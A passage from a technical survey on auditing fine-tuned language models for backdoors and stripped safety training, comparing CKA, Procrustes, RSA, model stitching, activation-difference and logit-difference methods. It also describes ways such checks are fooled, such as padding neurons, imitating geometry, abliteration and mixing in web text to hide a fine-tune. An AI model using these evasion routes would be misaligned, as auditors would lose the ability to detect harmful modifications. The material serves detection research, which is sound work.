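Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffling in image classifiers they had not built to show it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table, so they are stronger evidence of internal differences between equally good models than between models with nearly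 identical outputs. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

An auditor who can see log-probabilities should probably compare them directly, including those of unlikely answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a forbidden answer from one in a billion to one in 100,000 on certain prompts. A few hundred sampled responses would probably not include the answer, and the KL divergence on those prompts is only about 0.00001, but the answer's log-probability rises by 9.2.

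### How freely a hidden layer can vary

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network can change without changing the network's output. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output the same because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. But the similarity between inputs i and j, which was hᵢ · hⱼ, becomes Qhᵢ · Qhⱼ. The two are equal for all inputs only if Q just rotates or reflects the activations.

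Braun and colleagues described all the weights that solve a given task perfectly. Most solutions allow almost any hidden geometry. In one example, the researchers chose weights that correctly placed items in a hierarchy while the items' hidden representations formed the outline of an elephant. But in two families of solutions, the training data completely determines the table of similarities between inputs. One family has the smallest possible weights, and the other has the smallest combination of hidden activations and output weights.

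The choice of family strongly affected comparisons between networks. When the researchers let weights drift at random without changing the function, the correlation between similarity tables stayed constant within the special families and fluctuated unpredictably outside them. How well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

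Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into one of these families, at least in the linear case, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour such solutions because it tends towards small weights. That would help explain why networks trained separately by honest developers often have high CKA similarity, but this tendency offers no protection against someone who deliberately picks a different solution.

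Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still predicted the same label as before for every image in the training set.

An even simpler change is to add a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, which can respond to inputs in any way without affecting the output. In the idealised layer used earlier to show dilution, with ten features of variance 1, one such neuron with a variance of 30 would reduce CKA to about 0.10. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks padded this way lost accuracy faster. An auditor might therefore be able to detect padding by slightly disturbing a suspect model's weights, though the researchers did not test this on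 tampered models.

The same analysis shows that behaviour can change while representations stay fixed. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden activations but may give entirely different outputs. An auditor who checks only hidden layers would miss a fine-tune confined to the last layer. Comparing the last layer's weights as well would easily catch it, but other cases where the geometry matches and behaviour differs are harder to detect.

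### One pixel that imitates a whole picture

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built such a case with image classifiers. They trained one network on normal CIFAR-10 pictures. For other networks, they added to every training picture a single pixel whose position revealed the picture's class. These networks learned to use only the pixel, so they classified pictures perfectly with it and no better than chance without it.

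The researchers also controlled where each class's pixel appeared. In one version, classes that were close together in the normal network's representation had pixels close together in the picture. On pictures with the pixel, representational similarity analysis (RSA) then gave this network and the normal one a score about as high as two normal networks would get, even though the normal network was recognising animals and vehicles while the other was locating a dot. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions bore no relation to the normal network's geometry or reversed it.

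The imitation also worked across species. When the researchers replaced the pixel with a small patch, a network that relied on the patch matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. In a further experiment, they arranged the pixels only by category, for example with animate things near the bottom of the picture and inanimate ones near the top, without copying a measured geometry. According to the study's supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the resulting networks matched human brain recordings about as well as networks trained normally. Many features of natural pictures follow the same hierarchy of categories, so accidental imitation is quite plausible.

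The supplement connects this to an old dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland argued that two people have similar concepts if the concepts occupy similar positions in each person's space of brain activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that even identical positions could mean different things, because the dimensions could stand for different properties. For example, one person might place dogs at "small" for size and "medium" for speed, while another places them at "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness.

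An auditor could expose the networks that relied on a pixel with an ordinary test, because on pictures without the pixel they got low similarity scores and failed at the task. A competent backdoored model would pass that test. The experiment still shows that a high similarity score, even on inputs that contain the trigger, cannot establish that two models are responding to the same thing.

### Joining two networks together

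Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the first network up to some layer, adds a connecting layer called a stitch, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of the second network. The stitch is typically an affine map, T(h) = Mh + b, which is too simple to do much of the computation itself. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the second network alone, researchers usually take this to mean that the two layers are functionally similar.

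There are two ways to choose M and b. In task loss matching, the researcher trains the stitch on labelled examples to make the combined network's answers as accurate as possible. In direct matching, the researcher ignores the labels and minimises

‖T(h₁(x)) − h₂(x)‖

over a set of inputs, where h₁(x) is the first network's activation vector and h₂(x) is the one that the second network's remaining layers would normally receive.

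Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that task loss matching is misleading. They tested whether each layer of a network scored as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network, which seems a minimum requirement for a similarity measure. They also tested whether a measure could find the corresponding layer in a network trained from different random weights. The table shows how often each method succeeded on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers.

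| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining gap | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

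In one ResNet-18, Balogh and Jelasity could stitch the output of the last block into the position after the first block with no loss of accuracy, even though the two blocks do very different jobs. The last block has already sorted the pictures by class, so the stitch only needs to send the later layers a pattern for each class that leads them to the right answer. That pattern need not resemble anything a real picture would produce. To check this, the researchers trained detectors to recognise unusual activations, and for this pair of blocks the detector separated the stitched activations from normal ones perfectly.

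Their remedy is direct matching, which keeps the stitched activations close to the real ones. They ran sensitivity and specificity tests like those of Ding and colleagues on image classifiers. Direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.81 for sensitivity and 0.74 to 0.89 for specificity. Procrustes, which had looked like a good compromise in the BERT tests, ranged from 0.93 down to no significant correlation for specificity. However, direct matching rarely found the right counterpart in a transformer, and neither did any other method in the table.

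Balogh and Jelasity still think task loss matching can provide evidence of dissimilarity, because if even a stitch trained for the task cannot make two networks work together, their representations are probably incompatible. A successful stitch is much weaker evidence of similarity. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together models with very different biases, models trained for different tasks on different kinds of data, and even clustered random noise in place of a model. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to ordinary stitching's failure to account for invariances, the changes in input that each model disregards.

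Testing a stitched network on clean inputs also doesn't show how it responds to a trigger. The company with the downloaded chatbot and its base model could connect their layers directly, without a stitching layer, because the two models' neurons correspond. If it found a harmful response, it could feed the output of the suspect model's early layers into the base model's later layers and check whether the response persisted. This would help locate a backdoor the company already knew about, but would not help it discover one.

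### Do backdoored models resemble one another?

*Exploring Functional Similarities of Backdoored Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared the hard and soft predictions of image classifiers with different backdoors. The models did not behave alike, although the attacks generally shared the goal of sending any triggered picture to one chosen class. This matters for auditing because, if all backdoors changed behaviour in a similar way, an auditor could learn from known examples what the change looks like.

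Some attacks, including SSBA, produced similar behaviour across repeated training runs. Others varied widely, including WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each picture. Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training pictures keep their correct labels, tended to resemble one another. Attacks with visible triggers, or in which the attacker controls the training process, differed more. A detector calibrated on one family of attacks could therefore miss another, and a single example of an attack like WaNet would be a poor guide even to another run of the same attack.

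A backdoor's internal traces may be steadier. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers with four attacks, including WaNet, using several random seeds. Most of its measures of how the backdoor showed up in the representations varied by about 1% to 7% between seeds, though two others varied by about 17%.

In language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) planted two backdoors in the same model and compared the changes in activation that their triggers caused. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the backdoors were of the same type. For some pairs of different types, such as an inserted trigger and a particular writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. This suggests that different triggers can act through a shared mechanism. But the paired backdoors had the same purpose and often produced similar text,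 and the paper acknowledges that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity. An auditor would also need a trigger to measure these changes directly.

### Internal clues and visible harm

Looking inside a model is most useful when its outputs still seem normal. A change in representations can then give an auditor somewhere to look before anyone has seen the model misbehave, as with the calm questions about Harry Potter.

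The auditor still has to judge harm by the model's behaviour. A neuron with no outgoing weights can greatly lower a similarity score without changing the model's output, and a model with a nearly perfect score can approve fraudulent payments. A reproducible harmful response is also much better evidence than a low score, because other people can check it without agreeing on a similarity measure. If the auditor finds an internal difference but no harmful output, the difference may be innocent or the search may have missed the trigger. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how large such differences usually are in clean models.

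## Deciding how much difference is suspicious

Suppose the company with the downloaded chatbot runs 200 prompts through it and the base model, and gets a linear CKA of 0.94 at a middle layer. The company can't tell from that score alone whether the difference is alarming. It has to find out what scores harmless changes produce under the same conditions and see where 0.94 falls among them.

### Building a scale

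The easiest scale to build starts from pure chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the researchers keep one model's rows in place, shuffle the other's so that the inputs no longer match, and recompute the score. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

This procedure exposes scores inflated by using too few inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the chance level of CKA to the effective number of directions along which activations vary, not to the number of neurons, so the inflation may be smaller in a real layer than in random matrices. But shuffling only tests whether two models have anything in common, and a fine-tuned model and its base do, so a score of 0.94 would almost certainly pass the test with or without a backdoor.

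The company can measure the noise from its choice of prompts by randomly splitting the 200 in half, computing debiased CKA on each half, and repeating this many times. If the halves typically differ by 0.03, a gap of 0.01 between two suspects' scores means little. But this doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different collection of prompts. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models on five datasets and found that the scores changed drastically with the dataset, reaching 0.678 on film reviews. A threshold set on one collection of prompts therefore applies only to that collection.

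The auditor also needs to know how much clean models differ, which depends on the reference model. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports that seven ResNet-50 image networks, trained separately with different recipes, had a median CKA of 0.776 after correction for chance. Copies of image networks whose weights were rounded to eight bits to save memory scored 0.97 to 0.99. A CKA of 0.94 would therefore be high for separately trained networks but rather low for a compressed copy.

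The most relevant comparison for the company is with harmless fine-tunes of the same base. It can train some itself or download ones it has reason to trust, then compute each one's CKA with the base on the same prompts and at the same layer. The p-value formula still works if K is the number of harmless fine-tunes and the company counts those that score as low as the suspect or lower. Even if the suspect scores lower than all of them, p is 1/(K + 1), so a 5% threshold requires at least 19 harmless fine-tunes.

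If the company searches every layer and reports the lowest score, it must do the same for each harmless fine-tune. Otherwise it compares the suspect model's lowest score, which may be low by chance, with typical scores from the harmless fine-tunes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes the equivalent correction for researchers who report the best match among many pairs of layers.

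The harmless fine-tunes should also resemble the suspect in everything except harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes the same model on clean data and on corrupted versions of that data, then compares the results layer by layer with CKA and other measures. At the 40% corruption level, Qwen2, a small language model, classified reviews with about 94% accuracy when the corruption was typing errors, but 58% when it was flipped labels. An auditor could use such pairs to check whether a score separates damaging data from merely untidy data. The company cannot match the suspect's training data if it has never seen it, but it can match the training method and the approximate size of the change to the weights.

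### What fine-tuning does to CKA

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA for model fingerprinting. A developer who suspects a rival of passing off the developer's model as its own needs a similarity score that stays high after fine-tuning. *REEF* ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, through Llama-2-7B and six models known to derive from it, and compared the activations at layer 18.

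| Fine-tuned model | Tokens of further training | CKA with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 |

Unrelated models had an average CKA of 0.22 at the same layer. The finance model's CKA was slightly lower than that of Llemma, a mathematics model with 140,000 times as much further training. This stability is ideal for fingerprinting but makes an auditor's job harder. If further training on 700 billion tokens lowers CKA by only 0.004, a backdoor installed with a few thousand examples could easily cause no visible change.

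In newer measurements, related and unrelated models are harder to tell apart. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* repeated the test on base and instruction-tuned versions of seven more recent models. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 and related pairs 0.843, and the two groups still overlapped after debiasing. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B, from which it does not descend. The average similarity between unrelated models fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, so part of that similarity seems to come from training on similar text. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced REEF on 34 models and found it still useful for making a shortlist, since the correct match ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21.

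The company could use REEF to check that its chatbot descends from the base model its uploader named, but these results don't provide a general similarity score to expect from a normal fine-tune. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared the final layers of 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base and its instruction-tuned version. Debiased CKA ranged from about 0.68 to 0.97. The 560-million-parameter BLOOM pair scored lowest, while the 1.1-billion-parameter pair, instruction-tuned by the same developers, scored 0.91, so a threshold based on one would be useless for the other. The highest score came from two Pythia models trained separately, one of them on deduplicated text.

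Fine-tunes that make a model more dangerous can fall well inside this range. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The solutions contained nothing harmful, yet the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. On ordinary instructions, its CKA with the original at layer 18 was 0.840. *Beyond QA Matching* measured 0.816 at the same layer between the Qwen2.5-7B base and the official Instruct version. The prompts and preprocessing differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a threshold that flagged the fine-tuned model from the first study would probably flag the official release too.

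### Equal drift, unequal harm

Measuring the size of a change better would not solve this problem, because a smaller change can do as much harm as a larger one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) degraded satellite pictures with effects such as cloud and measured how far networks' representations moved. According to CKA, the representations of networks trained on satellite data moved less than those of general-purpose networks, but they lost just as much information about the task.

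In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models. They found a direction in the original model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting prompts that encouraged the trait with prompts that discouraged it. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction. Most of the variation between runs lay along a single axis. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%.

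The full set of seven movements was much more informative. Nghiem and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from them, and called a saved copy of a model dangerous if its actual rate exceeded 6%. On 468 copies from fine-tunes on new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. These error rates are low, but the researchers had first calibrated the monitor for each model on fine-tunes whose harm they had measured. They warn that a different architecture or training method may require recalibration. A planted backdoor that doesn't change how the model processes neutral prompts would also be hard for the monitor to detect.

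### Dividing by the harmless change

Zhu and colleagues use a simpler correction, which needs no examples of bad fine-tunes. At each layer, they compute CKA between the original and fine-tuned models twice, on 300 harmful requests and on 300 ordinary instructions, and divide one distance by the other:

r = (1 − CKA on harmful requests) / (1 − CKA on harmless instructions)

A ratio above 1 means fine-tuning changed the processing of harmful requests more. These are some of the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, which fulfilled 10.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 20.3% after.

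| Layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 0.957 | 1.88 |
| 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 26 | 0.775 | 0.844 | 1.45 |
| 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |

The ratio is highest in layers 20 to 26, where it lies between 1.45 and 2.27. An auditor looking only at CKA on harmful requests would instead pick out layer 35, where the score dropped to 0.459. But the score there dropped almost as far on harmless instructions, so the change in that layer is general. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaked lower, at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19, and was below 1 from layer 21 onwards.

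Layer 6 has nearly as high a ratio as layer 23, but it comes from dividing 0.024 by 0.011. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the high ratios in layers 2 to 11 as noise because the distances there are all below 0.035. Dividing two tiny numbers can produce a large ratio by accident, but ten consecutive layers with ratios above 1 is a lot for chance alone, even allowing for the similar activations of neighbouring layers. Recomputing the ratios on random halves of the prompts would show which are stable.

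The breadth of the two prompt sets could also affect the ratio. Harmful requests resemble one another more than general instructions do, and CKA is more sensitive to small changes on a narrow set of inputs, as the dog pictures showed. Any fine-tune might therefore produce some of the excess over 1. Breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger model had ratios below 1, but harmless fine-tunes of the same model would be a better baseline than 1. Zhu and colleagues' two 14-billion-parameter runs would be good candidates, since neither made the model more harmful.

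Their best evidence for the ratio comes from repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement away from refusal in selected layers. In the larger model, penalising layers 15 to 19 cut the rate of harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, below its level before fine-tuning. Extending the penalty to layer 23, into layers where the ratio was below 1, raised the rate to 19.3%. The smaller model needed a penalty on layers 19 to 32, all with ratios above 1, to return to 10.0%.

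An auditor can use this method only if they already suspect a particular kind of harm, such as weakened refusals, because someone has to write the harmful set. The company could also compare medical or financial questions with general ones, but if it tries 20 topics at a 5% threshold, it should expect about one false alarm from a harmless model. If a backdoor is triggered by a secret string, neither set would contain that string, and the ratio might stay close to its normal value.

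### What counts as a false alarm

Raju proposes Shesha, a stability score for a single model. It randomly splits a layer's neurons into two halves, uses each half to build a table of distances between inputs, and measures how well the two tables agree in rank order, averaged over 30 splits. A high score means that the geometry is spread across many neurons. To detect drift between two models, however, Raju uses 1 minus the rank correlation between their complete distance tables, which is a form of representational similarity analysis. Raju attributes the method's sensitivity partly to its response to rotations. The split-half score does respond to rotations, but the drift measure doesn't, because rotating all the neurons together leaves the complete table of cosine distances unchanged.

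On the 23 pairs of models, drift averaged 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. The larger number does not make Shesha a better detector. Raju then added increasing noise to 26 text-embedding models and set the alarm threshold at 5% drift for both measures. Shesha crossed the threshold first for 19 models and tied with CKA for the other seven, but a shared threshold favours whichever measure produces larger numbers.

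A fairer comparison considers every possible threshold. Raju compared the measures this way on models with small weight adjustments, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a damaged model gets a higher drift score than an undamaged one. The areas were 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA, so the three measures distinguished damaged models from undamaged ones almost equally well when each could have its own threshold.

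With fixed thresholds, Procrustes gave far more false alarms than Shesha or CKA. Among cases where accuracy had dropped by less than 1%, Procrustes flagged 44%, while Shesha and CKA each flagged 7.3%. (A figure in the paper gives 38.7% and 6.5%.) Procrustes is sensitive to small directions, which was an advantage earlier, but this sensitivity also makes it react to trivial disturbances. At the smallest weight adjustment, Procrustes measured 1.50% drift and Shesha measured 0.04%.

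Raju's definition of a false alarm suits monitoring a model for deterioration but not searching for backdoors. A good backdoor leaves accuracy intact, so detecting one would count as a false alarm. Raju tested noise, rounding and weight adjustments but no backdoors, and suggests reserving Procrustes for security-critical uses where any change deserves investigation.

### A scanner for removed safety training

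*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which looks for changes to a model's safety training. Safety training tends to separate harmful and benign content in a model's activations. AMS measures this separation in standard deviations (σ) and checks whether the direction associated with refusal has rotated. The researchers tested it on 14 model configurations from four families, each time setting the threshold on 13 and classifying the one left out.

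The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models (71%) correctly. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The individual measurements were also uncertain. The 95% intervals for σ had a median width of 3.4, and many crossed the threshold.

| Modification | Separation (σ) | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | 0.5–1.4 | Separation |
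| Llama-3.1, abliterated | 3.33 | Separation |
| Gemma-2-9b, abliterated | 4.54 | Direction only |
| DarkIdol, uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | Neither |

Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the direction it uses to refuse. In Gemma, this left the separation intact, so only the direction check detected the edit. DarkIdol passed both checks despite complying with 97% of harmful requests in the test. Its fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model responded to harmful content but not how it represented that content. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their fine-tuned models, a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the activations with about 98% accuracy, but could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Twenty harmful prompts were enough to expose DarkIdol's behaviour, so in this case ordinary behavioural testing worked better than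 either check.

### Why most alarms may be false

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

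The table holds the detection rate at 90% and varies the false-positive rate. The last column gives the minimum number of harmless fine-tunes needed to set a threshold with that false-positive rate by the ranking method described above.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Harmless fine-tunes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 9 |
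| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 19 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% | 199 |

Before the check, each model had a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. At the 5% false-positive rate, an alarm raises that chance to 15%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which 59 models to examine more closely, but an alarm is poor grounds for accusing anyone. If backdoors were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of the alarms would come from backdoored models.

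If the two tests' errors were independent, a second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged models, would leave about 8 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones. Errors from CKA and Procrustes scores on the same activations probably are not independent, because an unusual but harmless fine-tune is likely to cause a false alarm in both. The second test should examine something else, such as the weights, or the content of the change instead of its size.

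## Reading activation and output differences after a narrow fine-tune

The company can directly examine what changed by subtracting the base model's activations from its chatbot's and trying to interpret the resulting vector. That vector can contain information that CKA, Procrustes and CCA discard in their first step.

### A shift that centring removes

Suppose a fine-tune of the first model from the toy table in the opening section adds 2 to the model's first neuron and 3 to its second on every prompt.

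| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Either model after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake a cake? | (4, 1) | (6, 4) | (0.67, −1.67) |
| How do I bake bread? | (5, 2) | (7, 5) | (1.67, −0.67) |
| What is a sonnet? | (1, 5) | (3, 8) | (−2.33, 2.33) |

The same thing happens with any number of prompts and neurons. If fine-tuning adds a fixed vector c to every row xᵢ, the column averages rise by c as well. Centring subtracts those averages, so the centred matrices X and Y are identical. Putting Y = X into the two formulas gives

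CKA = ‖XᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖XᵀX‖) = 1

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖X‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …) = 0

The second line holds because the singular values of XᵀX are the squares of those of X, which add up to ‖X‖². The average activation difference over n inputs, meanwhile, is

(1/n) Σ [(xᵢ + c) − xᵢ] = c

So both measures give a perfect score however long c is, while the average difference in activations recovers c exactly. The finance model that scored 0.995 against Llama-2-7B could contain a large shift of this kind without scoring any lower.

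A real fine-tune changes the activations for each input by a different amount, c + rᵢ, where the rᵢ average to zero. Centring removes c, so the score measures only the rᵢ, while averaging the changes over inputs leaves only c. An auditor who computes only one of these ignores part of the change, and which part matters more depends on how fine-tuning changes the model.

### The Activation Difference Lens

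For narrow fine-tunes, the constant part is very informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study by Minder and colleagues that includes the false cake facts, found that such training shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction even on text unrelated to the training data. The researchers call their method for reading this shift the Activation Difference Lens.

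The auditor runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and records the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each sample. The auditor then subtracts one model's activations from the other's and averages the differences across samples, which gives five vectors, one per token position. The auditor doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of its subject.

The next step is to turn each vector into words. A language model ends by normalising its last layer's activations and multiplying them by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a logit, or raw score, for every token. The logit lens applies this final step to a vector v from the middle of the network:

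logit lens(v) = softmax(W · norm(v))

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the auditor reads the most probable tokens. Since normalising a vector removes most of the effect of its length, a small shift gives nearly the same list as a large one in the same direction. The drawback is that the method also produces a list when the shift is pure noise.

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent a concept in the same direction as the final layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that this may not be true, since each layer can store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation. They cite earlier work showing that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM.

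Patchscope, the second way of finding words, uses the model itself to translate the difference vector into words. The auditor writes a prompt containing several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends it with a question mark. The auditor then replaces the last token's activation with a scaled copy of the vector. If the model continues the pattern, it should output a word for what the vector represents. The output depends a good deal on the scale, so Minder and colleagues tried 30 values and had another language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words.

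One test model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from training only on number sequences. Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though an arrow came first with a probability of 0.953. The list for the model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the list for one of the cake models began with "Culinary".

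Finally, the auditor steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference vector to the model's activations as it generates text. This exaggerates what the model learned from the fine-tune. The researchers used the largest multiple at which the text stayed coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model wrote about a cosy cat coffee, and the steered finance model recommended tripling the risk.

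### How well an agent could use it

A person who already knows the purpose of a fine-tune can easily read it into a list of tokens, so Minder and colleagues asked an agent based on GPT-5 to describe the purpose instead. The agent received the token lists, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts. It could also send a limited number of its own prompts to both models. Another language model, given the true purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5.

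The 33 test models were built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, and one was the cat model. The other six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens readings, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
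| Lens readings, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No lens readings, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Reading the lens helped more than 50 rounds of questioning. But a grade of 2 is modest, since for a false-fact model it meant naming the general topic, such as cake baking, and the agent had to identify specific false claims to score higher. Still, an auditor who knows which topic to ask about has solved most of the problem described in the opening section.

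All 33 models had a narrow fine-tune, and the agent was told to look for one, so the 91% figure has no matching false-positive rate. A company that checked harmless models the same way would also get lists of tokens and a confident description, and would have to decide whether the description mattered.

The trace was still readable with an imperfect reference model. In a separate test, the researchers compared false-fact models with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model they were fine-tuned from. The difference then included all of the chat training too, yet the agent did about as well as before. The narrow final stage of training had evidently left a much more readable trace than the broad stage before it.

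### Why the shift appears

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by always representing "this is about cakes", even on the first token, before it has any evidence of the topic. The training data has no documents on other topics, where this would raise the loss.

They tested this by removing the shift. Let δ be the average difference vector and P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖² the matrix that extracts the part of an activation lying along δ. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced each activation h with

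P · h(base) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned)

so that the model behaved like its base along this one direction and was otherwise unchanged. Its predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but replacing other directions in it did similar damage, so the result for Gemma is hard to interpret.

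This explanation suggests making the training data less uniform as a remedy. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 web samples substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting, and with twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering had little more effect than in an unmodified model.

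Mixing made the fine-tune less effective, at least in small models. The Llama model's trace fell to its baseline level after the first 4,000 samples, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less, and a few relevant tokens always remained in Qwen's lists. The researchers intended mixing to make test models more realistic, but an uploader could also use it to hide the subject of a fine-tune cheaply, since web text is free.

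### Counting which words a fine-tune favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the same kind of trace in the output. They run both models on ordinary text and, at each position, compute the change in every token's logit:

Δ(v) = logit of token v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then score each token by how many of these 30,000 lists include it, and keep the highest-scoring tokens. Averaging the logit changes instead of counting gave noisy results or none.

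In a cake model, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. If other logits stayed the same, a rise of that size would make the word about 19 times as likely. A probability of one in ten million would still rise to only about one in 500,000. As with the forbidden answer in an earlier section, the change can be measured in the model's probabilities but is too small to notice in a sample of its responses.

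The method needs the two models to share a vocabulary, but it doesn't need their activations, so it could work on a model that an auditor can only reach through an online service, if the service returns enough token probabilities. If the service returns only the five most likely tokens, the two models' lists may hardly overlap.

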